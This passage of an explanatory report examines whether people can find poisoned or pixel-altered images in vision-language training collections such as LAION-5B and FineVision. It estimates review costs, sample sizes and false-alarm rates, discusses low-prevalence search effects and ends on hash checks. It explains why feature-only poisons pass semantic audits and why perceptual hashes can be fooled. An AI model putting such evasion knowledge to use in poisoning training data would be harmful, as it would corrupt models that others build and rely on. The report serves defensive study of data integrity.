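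This search didn't start from any particular subject, so it could in principle find tampering that nobody had thought to describe. The researchers tested it on poisoned images they had planted. With an older type of model, one version of the method ranked a poisoned image above a clean one at least 97 per cent of the time, even when the poisoned image's caption fitted. With a newer type of model, the figure for poisoned images with fitting captions fell to 71 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

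In the real collection, however, the researchers noticed repetition. A person can see that hundreds of cakes look alike without noticing anything about their pixels. A single altered photograph near the top of the ranking could still look normal to whoever checked it, and the researchers would have had no original to compare it with.

Other work on detecting pixel-level changes has mostly been done in the laboratory. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026), for example, tested its approach on face photographs and ImageNet pictures that the researchers had altered themselves. Such tests can show whether a detector works, but not whether anyone has tampered with a public collection. Nobody has reported finding feature-only poisons in LAION-5B or CommonPool, but this is weak evidence that there are none, because nobody appears to have looked for them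 systematically.

### The cost of looking at everything

Could people simply view the whole collection? Suppose one person looks at each of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion entries for 1.9 seconds, the slower of the two speeds implied by the pay for ImageNet-style grids. The work would take

5,850,000,000 × 1.9 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 3.1 million hours.

At $9 an hour, that is about $28 million in wages. The work would take roughly 1,540 people a year at 2,000 hours each. CommonPool would take about 6.8 million hours and cost $61 million.

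A large AI company could afford this, but a university group or a small nonprofit like LAION hardly could. The total cost would be higher because the calculation leaves out management, software, storage and checks on the reviewers' work. If three people looked at every image, as ImageNet's planners intended, the wages alone would be about $83 million.

Besides its cost, a review would face legal and practical obstacles. Reviewers of an unfiltered web collection would encounter abuse images that most people can't legally seek out, so software would have to remove the known ones first, and staff would need a way to report the rest. Reviewers also couldn't see images whose links had died. If dead links were as common as in the CommonPool download, more than a billion of LAION-5B's images would be missing.

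The pass would also have to be repeated, at least in part, whenever the collection grew or websites replaced their pictures.

For $28 million in wages, each picture would get as much time as an annotator spends on one image in a grid of 48. That is long enough to see that a picture shows a passport or that its caption is nonsense, so a full pass would probably improve the collection in many ways. It would likely be much less useful for finding faint alterations. The students who compared single images with a few clean samples spent 3.3 seconds on each and still missed about half of the subtlest changes. Reviewing the collection at their pace would raise the wages to about $48 million.

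## Who looks at the images in an instruction-tuning corpus?

Usually nobody looks at every image in an instruction-tuning corpus. The people who assemble it check samples, mainly to see whether software has converted older datasets correctly. People had already looked at many of the images when labelling or captioning them for other projects. A few corpora are built by paying people to describe or ask about each image, and these come closest to full human review.

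### Text from a model that never saw the pictures

LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, set the pattern for much of what followed. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) started with photographs of everyday scenes from COCO, a research collection in which people had already captioned the pictures and marked the objects. They gave the captions and object positions to a text-only version of the language model GPT-4 and had it write questions and answers as if it could see the picture.

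"Visual Instruction Tuning" includes an example based on a photograph of people loading luggage into a black SUV in an underground car park. In place of the image, GPT-4 received five captions and a list of objects, such as a person and a backpack, each with four numbers for its position. It wrote a conversation about the vehicle, a description of the scene and a question about the challenges the people faced. The process produced 158,000 samples. The only new human annotation was a few examples of each type, which the researchers wrote by hand to guide GPT-4.

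People had therefore seen the photographs, but nobody had to compare them with the new text. *HalluciDoctor* (2023) used other models to check the objects, relations and attributes mentioned in LLaVA's data and in a smaller machine-written dataset. In both, it found several kinds of mismatch between the text and the pictures.

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes a larger mixture of 665,000 samples for the next version of the model, LLaVA-1.5. Most of the additions came from existing academic datasets of questions about pictures. According to *DICS* (2026), which tests ways of selecting training data, the mixture includes 40,000 conversations with no picture, so at most about 625,000 samples have an image to inspect.

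### What FineVision's reviewers check

FineVision, released in September 2025, applies the same approach to far more material. Wiedmann and colleagues collected more than 200 public datasets from hosting sites, code repositories, project pages and shared folders on services such as Google Drive. After filtering and merging, they had 185 subsets with 24.3 million samples. About a third of these contain only text, and the rest contain 17.3 million images in total.

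Each dataset stored its annotations in its own way, so each needed its own conversion script. The AI model Claude studied the format, proposed how to turn the annotations into conversations and wrote the script. A human reviewer then checked the work at three points:

1. The reviewer read the conversion plan and the question templates.
2. The reviewer examined a trial run of the script.
3. After the conversion, the reviewer looked at a random sample of the output.

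In the final sample, the reviewer checked whether the script had used all the source annotations, whether the format was right and whether the wording varied enough. If the script had missed a field, for example, the reviewer gave instructions and ran that stage again. Reviewers also checked for unsafe content. For subsets used to train models to operate software from screenshots, they checked that a small sample of the recorded actions would work.

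Wiedmann and colleagues don't say how many samples the reviewers looked at. If it was 100 per subset, they saw 18,500 samples, or less than 0.1 per cent of the corpus. Coverage would also have been uneven, since 100 samples is about a third of a subset with 313 medical images but only one in 17,000 of a subset with 1.74 million photographs of everyday objects.

Software discarded image files that wouldn't open, turned pictures the right way up, converted them to RGB, and shrank those with a side longer than 2,048 pixels. This limit probably affects few ordinary photographs, since the median picture in the general question-answering subsets is about 641 × 516 pixels. A 4000 × 3000 photograph would shrink to 2048 × 1536, which would roughly halve the strength of a random pixel-level change. But later users also train on the smaller copy, so a reviewer who opens it at full size sees the same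 file that the training software reads.

Researchers also looked at some images while removing duplicates. Software compared the pictures and flagged subsets that seemed to overlap, and the researchers inspected these before deciding whether to merge them. For example, they merged three versions of one collection of science diagrams. The software treats pictures with slightly different cropping or brightness as copies, so it would probably class a faintly altered photograph as a duplicate without flagging the alteration.

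Finally, two AI models scored all 88.9 million exchanges in the corpus from 1 to 5 on four measures. A text-only model judged the formatting and whether the answer was relevant to the question. A vision-language model judged how much the question depended on seeing the picture and whether the picture contained what was needed to answer it. None of the four prompts included both the picture and the answer, so no score directly measured whether the answer was true of the picture. Wiedmann and colleagues do list image-text alignment among the checks in their data cleaning, which was also automatic.

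The researchers didn't use the scores to decide what went into the corpus either. When they trained models without the low-scoring exchanges, the results were generally no better than with the full set. They released the scores alongside the data for others to use.

### Images that come from older datasets

FineVision's reviewers worked with pictures that others had already used in earlier datasets. COCO photographs appear in several subsets, including LLaVA's 158,000 samples. Wiedmann and colleagues count 157,710 images in their copy of the LLaVA data, although they describe it as built on about 118,000 COCO photographs. FineVision's total of 17.3 million images therefore includes repeats, and the number of distinct pictures is lower.

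Other images came from the open web through LAION, whose collections supplied three of FineVision's subsets. Together these contain about 1.5 million images, or 9 per cent of the total. The largest, DenseFusion, has just over a million. A picture in this subset began on a website, where Common Crawl recorded its address. LAION's software selected it, DenseFusion downloaded it and used AI models to describe it, and FineVision's script converted the result. A reviewer of FineVision can tell whether the script kept the picture and its description together, but has no record of what the picture looked like when it first appeared online.

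Collections also contain other collections. *Does the Question Really Matter?* (2026) describes Vision-Flan as a dataset with expert-written instructions for 187 kinds of task. Its images, however, all come from public academic datasets. FineVision includes a filtered version of Vision-Flan and a second subset that pairs Vision-Flan's images with new text written by an AI model. The Cauldron, another popular corpus, combines 50 datasets. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes a corpus of 22 million samples, also assembled from existing instruction-tuning sets.

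Reusing images saves a lot of work, and the many users of well-known datasets might have noticed obvious faults. But anyone who reuses an image relies on the original curators to have collected an intact file and on everyone since to have passed it on unchanged. Vision-Flan's good reputation rests mostly on its tasks and annotations, so it is much weaker evidence about the pixel values of images that its experts took from elsewhere.

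### Collections that people describe

For PixMo, Deitke and colleagues gathered web images on about 70 topics, including street signs, memes, food and blurry photographs, and had annotators describe them aloud. At first, three annotators described each image for at least 60 seconds. Later, one annotator did so for at least 90. The recordings also served as evidence that a person, not a vision-language model, had produced the description.

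The annotators had seven questions to answer, six of them about ordinary content and style. The other was about which subtle details were noticeable, which is closer to a search for oddities than anything in ImageNet's labelling task. A text-only language model then turned the transcripts into a caption. A person therefore looked closely at every picture in this part of PixMo, but nobody necessarily compared the picture with the final caption.

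Other parts of PixMo involved much less human inspection. A language model wrote 214,000 questions and answers from the finished captions alone. Another part contains 255,000 charts, tables and other documents that software drew from machine-written code, and a language model used that code to write the questions. For a counting dataset of web photographs, an object detector supplied the answers. People verified the 1,080 images set aside for testing, but the 36,000 training images kept the detector's answers.

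*Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor collection, which was released in December 2025 and is mostly video. It also includes 72,000 questions about sets of two to five related pictures, using 96,000 different images. Annotators looked at each set and wrote a question. A language model drafted an answer, and the annotator either accepted it or asked for changes until it was right, so a person did compare the pictures with the words. But the full training mixture also draws on dozens of existing image datasets and on machine-written data, including 188,000 samples about several charts, tables or documents at once.

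Molmo2 also contains a rare example of annotators looking for visual faults. In one task, they clicked on things in videos that matched a description, and for AI-generated videos these could include "visual artifacts/anomalies". This shows that annotators can be asked to label more than the subject of a picture, but the faults had to be visible enough to click on, so it is little evidence of whether annotators would notice pixel-level changes.

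| Collection | Source of the images | Who or what wrote the text | Did a person look at each image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's 158,000 samples | COCO | GPT-4, from captions and object positions | Yes, but for COCO, before the new text existed |
| FineVision | More than 200 public datasets | People and AI models, depending on the source | Only a sample during conversion |
| PixMo's spoken descriptions | The web | People, with a language model as editor | Yes, for at least 60 seconds |
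| Molmo2's questions about sets of pictures | A pool of captioned images | People wrote the questions and approved machine-drafted answers | Yes |

### When the text fits the picture

Suppose someone had changed pixels in the photograph of the black SUV before it entered one of these collections. A reviewer would still see a car park, a few people and a lot of luggage. The question would be what type of vehicle it was, and the answer would be a black SUV. The text would be well formatted, the question answerable and the answer correct.

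Such a reviewer would therefore find nothing to object to in a feature-only poison. Even a careful reviewer who rewrote the answer in more detail would leave the altered pixels unchanged.

The newer automatic audits also focus on meaning. *Evian* (2026) describes one that separately checks whether the text matches the picture, whether the reasoning holds and whether the facts are right. This audit may find many ordinary faults, but a correct statement about a black SUV would pass all three checks. *Evian* also notes that AI judges can be biased and unstable, and calls reliable curation at this scale an unsolved problem.

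Whether a reviewer could detect an altered image by reading its text depends partly on how the text was written. GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's text without receiving the photographs, so a change to the pixels couldn't have affected it. In DenseFusion and similar datasets, the models that write the text process the image itself. An alteration might mislead such a model into describing something that isn't there. A person reading the description might notice the error, but would probably take it for an ordinary mistake by the model. If the alteration didn't affect that particular model, there would be no error to notice.

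Anyone who compares the answer with the photograph can easily catch a label-changing poison, such as an answer that calls the vehicle a red bicycle. FineVision's relevance score wouldn't flag it, because "a red bicycle" is a relevant answer to a question about the type of vehicle.

Smaller mismatches are harder to agree on. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) analyses a dataset in which three annotators marked the parts of machine-written text that a picture contradicted or didn't support. Between 80 and 86 per cent of the marked characters were marked by only one annotator. Some of the disagreement was about where an error began and ended, and some was about statements that were true but hard to verify, such as the correct name of a place that nothing in the picture spelled out. The figure suggests that two careful readers can disagree about a long description, but not that they would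 miss an obvious mismatch.

Accidental errors are also common in machine-written text. Wiedmann and colleagues mention Docmatix, a large collection of questions about documents, whose creators removed about 15 per cent of the question-answer pairs because the answers were invented or the questions couldn't be answered. A wrong answer in such a collection, like a noisy web caption, is little reason to suspect tampering.

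### The cost of looking at every image

Cost is a much smaller obstacle here than it is for LAION-5B. If one person spent 1.9 seconds on an image for each of the 665,000 samples in LLaVA-1.5's mixture, the work would take

665,000 × 1.9 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 350 hours.

The wages would come to about $3,200 at $9 an hour, or about $2,100 at the $6 an hour that Krishna and colleagues paid. One person working full time could finish in roughly nine weeks. The true figures would be lower, because some samples have no picture and many others share a picture with another sample.

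The same calculation gives the following times for one person to view every image, at the speed of ImageNet-style labelling and at the pace of the students who looked for suspicious images. The image counts for The Cauldron and FineVision come from Wiedmann and colleagues.

| Collection | Images to view | Hours at 1.9 seconds | Wages at $9 an hour | Hours at 3.3 seconds | Wages at $9 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
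| LLaVA-1.5's mixture | 665,000 (upper limit) | 350 | $3,200 | 610 | $5,500 |
| PixMo's described images | 712,000 | 380 | $3,400 | 650 | $5,900 |
| The Cauldron | 2.0 million | 1,060 | $9,500 | 1,830 | $16,500 |
| FineVision | 17.3 million | 9,130 | $82,000 | 15,860 | $143,000 |

Research groups already pay for far more human attention than a quick look at every image in LLaVA-1.5's mixture would take. PixMo's annotators recorded 1.3 million descriptions of at least 60 seconds each, or more than 21,600 hours of speech, which is about 60 times as long. At $9 an hour, those recordings would cost at least $195,000.

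Even so, a full pass may seem expensive compared with the rest of a small project. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* reports that training LLaVA-1.5 took about 26 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, which would cost only about $1,000 even at $5 an hour for each processor. A group on a tight budget could review and train on a random half of the data, since the model kept more than 98 per cent of its performance in the paper's experiment with half the data.

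Even if a group can have someone look at every image, the review is still limited by what people can see and what they are asked. As with LAION-5B, reviewers who checked every image at labelling speed would find plainly wrong answers much more reliably than faint alterations, especially if they were asked only whether the answer fitted the picture.

### Are smaller, curated collections safer?

A common reply is that these corpora need less inspection than a web crawl because people know where the data came from. FineVision gives this some support. It names the source of each subset, so if one of the original datasets turns out to be compromised, users can find and remove the part that came from it. And while LAION-5B and CommonPool consist of links, FineVision distributes the images themselves, so a website can't replace a picture after a reviewer has checked it.

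Collections like PixMo offer more protection for the text. Their creators hired the annotators, kept the recordings and know how each description was made, so an outsider would find it much harder to insert a false description there than in a web-scale corpus, where the caption may be whatever a website's owner typed.

The case is weaker for the pictures. If a photograph came from COCO, we know who first selected it, but not whether the copy in a shared folder is identical to the file they released. FineVision's sources also include about 1.5 million LAION images, so part of this curated corpus has the same origins as a web crawl. Wiedmann and colleagues leave stronger audits of licensing provenance, privacy and bias to future work. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found abuse images in a smaller dataset several years after its release, so modest size doesn't guarantee that anyone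 has looked carefully.

No published study appears to have compared how often tampering occurs in curated and web-scale collections, so the claim that curated ones are safer rests mainly on how people build them. The claim is most convincing where the creators made the images themselves, as with PixMo's charts and documents. It is less convincing for PixMo's described photographs, because the creators took them from the web, although they know who described each one.

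## What are the odds of finding a few altered images among millions?

The odds are poor unless reviewers look at a very large sample or already know where to look. A small sample will probably contain no altered images. A larger one may contain a few, but reviewers will miss some of them and flag thousands of harmless pictures. People also tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is very rare.

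### How many images a random sample needs

Suppose one image in every 10,000 is altered. An image drawn at random then has a 0.9999 chance of being unaltered. The chance that two images are both unaltered is 0.9999 × 0.9999, and each further image multiplies the figure by 0.9999 again. For a prevalence *p*, the chance that a random sample of *n* images contains at least one altered image is therefore

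1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If one image in 10,000 is altered, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one altered image. A 95 per cent chance takes about 30,000 images. At any low prevalence *p*, the sample needed for a 95 per cent chance is roughly 3 divided by *p*.

That sample would be enough if reviewers recognised every altered image they saw. If they flag only a share *h* of them, the calculation uses *p* × *h* instead of *p*. In a test by Liu and colleagues, students flagged 49.4 per cent of one group of images with noise-like changes, which raises the required sample to about 61,000. In a test by Zeng and colleagues, experts flagged about 14 per cent of feature-only poisons, which raises it to about 214,000.

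| Images in the random sample | Chance that it contains an altered image | Chance that reviewers flag one, at a hit rate of 49.4% | Chance that reviewers flag one, at a hit rate of 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 39% | 13% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 77% | 34% |
| 61,000 | Over 99% | 95% | 57% |
| 214,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 95% |

The labour is affordable. At the students' pace of 3.3 seconds per image, one person could view 214,000 images in about 196 hours, for about $1,800 at $9 an hour. But the experts also flagged 9.13 per cent of clean images, and at that rate they would flag about 19,500 unaltered images here. The 95 per cent is only the chance that at least one altered image is among all those flagged.

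Finding no altered images in a sample is also weak evidence that the whole dataset has none. If reviewers who never miss an altered image find none in 30,000 random pictures, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 10,000 is altered. A collection the size of LAION-5B could still contain almost 585,000 altered images.

### When the number of altered images stays the same

Published work finds that a very small share or number of poisoned examples can be enough to change a model's behaviour. If the number needed doesn't grow with the dataset, reviewers will find the altered images harder to spot in a larger collection.

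*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested how the amount of clean data affects poisoning attacks by fine-tuning language models on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 clean examples. The attacks succeeded with similar numbers of poisoned examples at all three sizes. Changing one training setting affected the number needed more than adding clean data did. The experiment used text, so it doesn't prove that the same holds for images.

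If it does hold for images, prevalence falls as the collection grows, so the sample has to grow in proportion. The table below assumes 100 altered images in each collection and gives the random sample size needed for a 95 per cent chance of flagging at least one.

| Collection | Prevalence | If reviewers miss nothing | At a hit rate of 49.4% | At a hit rate of 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5's mixture, at most 665,000 images | 1 in 6,650 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 140,000 |
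| FineVision, 17.3 million | 1 in 173,000 | 510,000 | 1.0 million | 3.6 million |
| LAION-5B, 5.85 billion | 1 in 58.5 million | 173 million | 350 million | 1.2 billion |

In every row, reviewers must inspect about 3, 6 or 21 per cent of the collection, depending on their hit rate. A small team could manage that for LLaVA-1.5's mixture. For LAION-5B, the 6 per cent sample would take about 320,000 hours at the students' pace and cost nearly $2.9 million in wages.

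### Dozens of true flags among a hundred thousand false ones

A full review avoids the uncertainty of sampling but produces far more false alarms. Suppose reviewers look at every picture in a collection of a million, 100 of which are altered. The students flagged 12.46 per cent of clean images as well as 49.4 per cent of those with noise-like changes. At these rates, the flags would include

100 × 0.494 ≈ 49 altered images, and

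999,900 × 0.1246 ≈ 124,600 unaltered ones.

About one flag in 2,500 would be correct. At the experts' rates for feature-only poisons, there would be 14 correct flags and about 91,300 false ones, so about one flag in 6,500 would be correct. Picking images at random would find one altered image in 10,000, so the experts' flags would be correct only about one and a half times as often as random picks.

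Spending one minute on each of the 124,600 flagged images would take a person about a year of full-time work. This closer look might still not show which ones were altered, because many harmless web pictures contain odd textures or heavy compression. A developer could instead delete everything flagged, but that would remove an eighth of the collection and leave half of the altered images in it.

Reviewers could instead flag only the pictures they are surest about. If they cut their false alarms to one in 20,000, they would wrongly flag about 50 images in this collection, and would need to find about 50 altered ones for half of their flags to be correct. But with the students' rough d′ of 1.1 for noise-like changes, their hit rate would fall to about 0.3 per cent, so on average they would find less than one of the 100 altered images.

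### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a second person looks at the flagged images and the developer keeps only the flags on which both agree. If the second reviewer has the same hit and false-alarm rates and judges independently, the rates multiply. For the noise-like changes, this gives

0.494 × 0.494 = 24.4 per cent of altered images, and

0.1246 × 0.1246 = 1.55 per cent of unaltered ones.

In the collection of a million, the two reviewers would both flag about 24 altered images and 15,500 unaltered ones. Requiring both to flag an image removes seven-eighths of the false alarms, but also half of the correct flags. About one in 640 of the remaining flags is correct, compared with one in 2,500 before.

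The improvement from each reviewer depends on the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Here that ratio is about 4, so each reviewer who flags an image makes it about four times as likely to be altered. For the feature-only poisons, the ratio is about 1.5. Two experts would agree on 2 of those altered images and about 8,300 unaltered ones, so the developer would lose most of the correct flags for very little gain. If reviewers flagged altered and unaltered images at the same rate, adding a second reviewer would reduce the number of flagged images without making the remaining flags more likely to be correct.

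The developer could instead keep an image on the list if either reviewer flags it. Two independent reviewers would then find 74 of the 100 images with noise-like changes, but would raise about 234,000 false alarms.

Real reviewers' misses are unlikely to be fully independent. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, showed people several hundred pictures of scattered letters, each twice, and asked whether there was a T among the Ls. If misses were random, the share of targets missed both times should equal the two miss rates multiplied together. It almost exactly did when the letters were white on plain grey. When the letters varied in contrast against a noisy background, people missed many of the faint Ts both times.

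*Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports a similar pattern in a later experiment. In displays that produced many repeated misses, people missed the same target twice in 12.8 per cent of cases, compared with the 6.8 per cent expected by chance.

Both experiments tested the same person twice, and two people's judgments may differ more than one person's do between tests. But if some alterations are too faint for almost anyone to see, a second reviewer will tend to miss the same ones as the first. Two reviewers may also flag the same odd but harmless pictures. Requiring both to agree would then remove fewer false alarms than the calculation suggests, and keeping every image that either reviewer flags would add fewer hits.

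### Rare targets are easier to miss

Research on visual search suggests that reviewers may do worse when only one image in 10,000 is altered than they did in experiments where altered images were common. The calculations so far do not account for this possible drop in performance.

In 2005, the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner varied how often a target appeared in the pictures that people searched. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect, and have since found it in searches for simple shapes, road hazards, weapons in baggage scans and signs of cancer. It also affects trained radiologists and airport security officers, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence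 effect with probe trials*.

The most realistic test took place in a hospital. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. They added the cases slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1 per cent of what the radiologists saw. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, knowing it was a study, and missed only 12 per cent. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

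Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. But lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists presumably had at least as much reason to be careful when they believed the patients were real.

Even rarer targets may be harder to find. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 per cent of items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Players had less chance to learn what the rarest items looked like, which may explain part of the gap.

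### Caution and feedback

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, people were no worse at telling targets from other things when targets were rare, but they required stronger evidence before reporting one. As a result, they missed more targets but usually raised fewer false alarms. The size of the effect is uncertain because small studies tended to report larger effects, possibly because weaker results went unpublished. Most of the studies also used a prevalence of 2 to 5 per cent, and few went below 1 per cent.

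A similar shift in dataset review would reduce both correct detections and false alarms. If the students became cautious enough to flag only 2.5 per cent of clean images, with the same d′ of 1.1, their hit rate for noise-like changes would fall from 49.4 to about 20 per cent. In the collection of a million images, they would find 20 altered images instead of 49, but raise about 25,000 false alarms instead of 124,600. This caution makes sense for someone who wants to avoid wasted work, but it suits security less well if a few missed images are enough to cause harm.

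Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every picture whether they had been right, possibly because repeatedly being told there was nothing to find taught them to expect nothing. Dataset reviewers rarely get such feedback about tampering, because nobody knows which images are altered. Their caution may therefore increase less than that of people in many laboratory studies.

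A crowd-labelling experiment supports this. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, used a phone app on which people compete to label medical images, sometimes for cash prizes. In six days, 803 people made more than 300,000 judgements about whether a picture showed a skin cancer or a harmless mole. Each block of 80 images contained either 20 or 50 per cent cancers. When the app told people whether each answer was right, they were more reluctant to call an image cancer in the blocks with fewer cancers, and they missed more of them. Without this feedback, prevalence had no significant effect on that reluctance.

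Feedback in a block with few cancers also made people more cautious in the next block, sometimes even a day later. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to ordinary annotation, although its 20 per cent prevalence is still 2,000 times that of one altered image in 10,000.

### Attention during a long search

Attention can also drift when very little happens. Psychologists call the decline in detection during a long watch the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report occasional jumps of twice the usual length. They missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour.

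*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes vigilance experiments, where a missed signal disappears, from medical screening, where an image stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. The vigilance decrement may therefore not apply in full to image review. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, people who searched for faint letters missed about as many on the second showing as on the first. But half of the pictures contained a target and the sessions were fairly short, so this is weak evidence about reviewers who spend days looking at almost nothing but ordinary photographs.

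Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured wandering attention more directly in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The T appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect.

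People in this experiment missed more targets when targets were rare, even though they received no feedback. So withholding feedback doesn't prevent the effect, even if it makes people less cautious. The result also complicates the explanation based on caution, because someone who has stopped paying attention may never consider whether a target is present.

Dataset review would probably be much duller. If one image in 10,000 were altered, a reviewer working at the students' pace would see an altered image about every nine hours. At a hit rate of 49.4 per cent, the reviewer would flag one about every 19 hours. One person would take about 23 working weeks to view a million images.

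### When the target is barely visible

A T, a gun or a tumour is usually clear once someone notices it. Many pixel-level changes have no definite shape or location, so a reviewer may look straight at one and see only a slightly grainy photograph. The search experiments are therefore a better guide to finding visible patches and strange objects than to finding poisons that contain neither.

Caution in flagging images matters less for very faint changes, because reviewers could barely detect them. With the experts' d′ of roughly 0.25, cutting false alarms to 2.5 per cent would lower the hit rate from 14 to about 4 per cent, but even at 14 per cent, their flags were only slightly better than random choices.

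Rarity may also have the opposite effect when the target is vague. Wolfe describes an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people judged whether dots ranging from blue to purple were blue. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue. In later work, this tended to happen when people received no feedback, and feedback reversed it.

Judging whether a photograph looks suspicious may be more like judging the dots than looking for a T, because photographs vary gradually in how odd they look. Reviewers who find nothing for hours might therefore start flagging ordinary compression marks. They would probably catch a few more altered images but raise many more false alarms.

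### Looking where altered images are likely to be

Random sampling works best for estimating how common altered images are. It is often a poor way to find them if they are clustered, for example by website, contributor or topic. A reviewer who samples the right group can then do far better.

Suppose all 100 altered images in the collection of a million came from a single source that supplied 10,000 pictures, so that one in 100 of its pictures was altered. A random sample of about 300 pictures from that source would have a 95 per cent chance of containing an altered one, whereas a sample from the whole collection would need 30,000. Reviewers who catch only 49.4 per cent of the altered images they see would need about 600 pictures for the same chance of catching one, and those who catch 14 per cent would need about 2,100. False alarms would also make up a smaller share of flags. If reviewers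 looked at all 10,000 pictures, about one flag in 26 would be correct at the students' rates for noise-like changes.

But someone first has to identify the source. If the collection has 100 sources of the same size and nobody knows which one to suspect, taking 300 pictures from each gives 30,000, the size of the original random sample. Targeting saves work only when outside evidence suggests where to look, such as a new contributor, an expired web domain or a file that has changed since an earlier download.

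Counting the flags from each source is unlikely to show which one contains the altered images either. At the students' false-alarm rate, a clean source of 10,000 pictures would produce about 1,246 flags, and chance would typically move that count up or down by about 33. The 100 altered images would add only about 37. Counts from real sources would vary more, because some sources contain many more odd-looking pictures than others, as was true of the collections in the student experiment.

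Software can rank images by how unusual they are so that reviewers know where to look. A search of this kind found 798 similar birthday cakes in CC3M. A random sample of 10,000 images from that collection would have contained only two or three of the cakes, too few to seem suspicious.

A ranking can also lead reviewers to skip the altered images if they rely on it alone. Zeng and colleagues tested five automatic methods for choosing the images most likely to be clean, using small photographs. For one feature-only poison, all 100 images that one method chose from the targeted category were altered, while a random choice would have included only about ten altered images. Another method did slightly better than chance on the same poison but worse than chance on a different one.

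Targeted samples also can't show how common altered images are in the rest of the collection. If reviewers check 2,100 pictures from a suspect source and flag none, that offers some reassurance about that source but none about the others. To follow up suspicions and also estimate overall prevalence, a developer has to reserve some of the reviewers' time for randomly chosen images.

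## Which changes to review would catch more?

Software checks would probably catch more altered images than any change to how people look at them. Comparing files with trusted originals is the most reliable check, but most teams don't have the originals. Automatic screening has worked well in laboratory tests, with some serious failures. Better displays are cheap, and planting test images would show how much reviewers miss, but people would still struggle to see the faintest alterations.

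### Comparing each image with its original

The student experiment by Liu and colleagues showed that people find alterations more easily with the original beside them. But if reviewers compared a million images with their originals, and 100 of the images had noise-like changes, they would flag 62 altered images and about 52,300 unaltered ones at the students' rates.

A computer can make the same comparison exactly by subtracting one file's pixel values from the other's. Any nonzero result means that the pixel has changed. A team that has the originals can therefore use a computer to find the differences and needs people only to find out why a file differs.

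Subtraction gives a clear answer only if the two files should be identical. If a website has recompressed a photograph, many of its pixels will differ slightly from the original, and a deliberate change of similar size will be hard to detect. Resizing and cropping cause further differences, even after software has lined up the two pictures.

Getting the originals is usually the hard part. Many web-scale datasets contain only links. Instruction-tuning corpora are easier to check because many of their pictures come from well-known collections. For example, a team that got its COCO photographs from a shared folder can download them again from COCO's site and compare the two sets.

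### Hashes recorded at collection

A maintainer who can't distribute the original images can publish a cryptographic hash of each one. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. The same file always produces the same number, and changing a single bit produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. Hashes for LAION-5B's 5.85 billion entries would take up about 187 gigabytes, compared with several hundred terabytes for the images.

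When a dataset consists of links, a web address may have a new owner by the time users download the picture. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found this weakness in all ten datasets they examined for *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), although they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They recommended that maintainers record a hash of each picture at collection and publish it with the link, so that the download software can discard any file whose hash doesn't match.

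At first, only two of the ten datasets, both collections of faces, published hashes, and most of the popular download scripts for those two didn't check them. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six more datasets began publishing hashes: CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the most popular download program, but it is optional, so the published hashes protect only users who turn it on.

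Strict hash checking also discards many harmless pictures. Carlini and colleagues compared CC3M's original images, downloaded in 2018, with what the same links returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Enforcing the check would discard the other 1.8 million, or 62 per cent of the pictures still available. Hashes alone can't distinguish resized pictures from tampered ones.

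Perceptual hashes, which stay similar when a picture changes slightly, would keep more of these images. The researchers rejected these hashes as a defence because an attacker could design an altered picture to pass the check.

A matching hash proves only that the file is the same one the maintainer recorded. If someone altered a photograph before the maintainer first recorded it, the hash will match the altered version, which will then pass every later check. LAION, for example, computed its hashes only after it had released LAION-5B, so they can't reveal changes made between the release and the hashing.

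Carlini and colleagues note that general web crawls such as Common Crawl have no trusted snapshot to compare against. They suggest, as one option, trusting a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to alter many sites, but the rule would also exclude every harmless picture that appears only once.

### Better viewing and a "looks altered" answer

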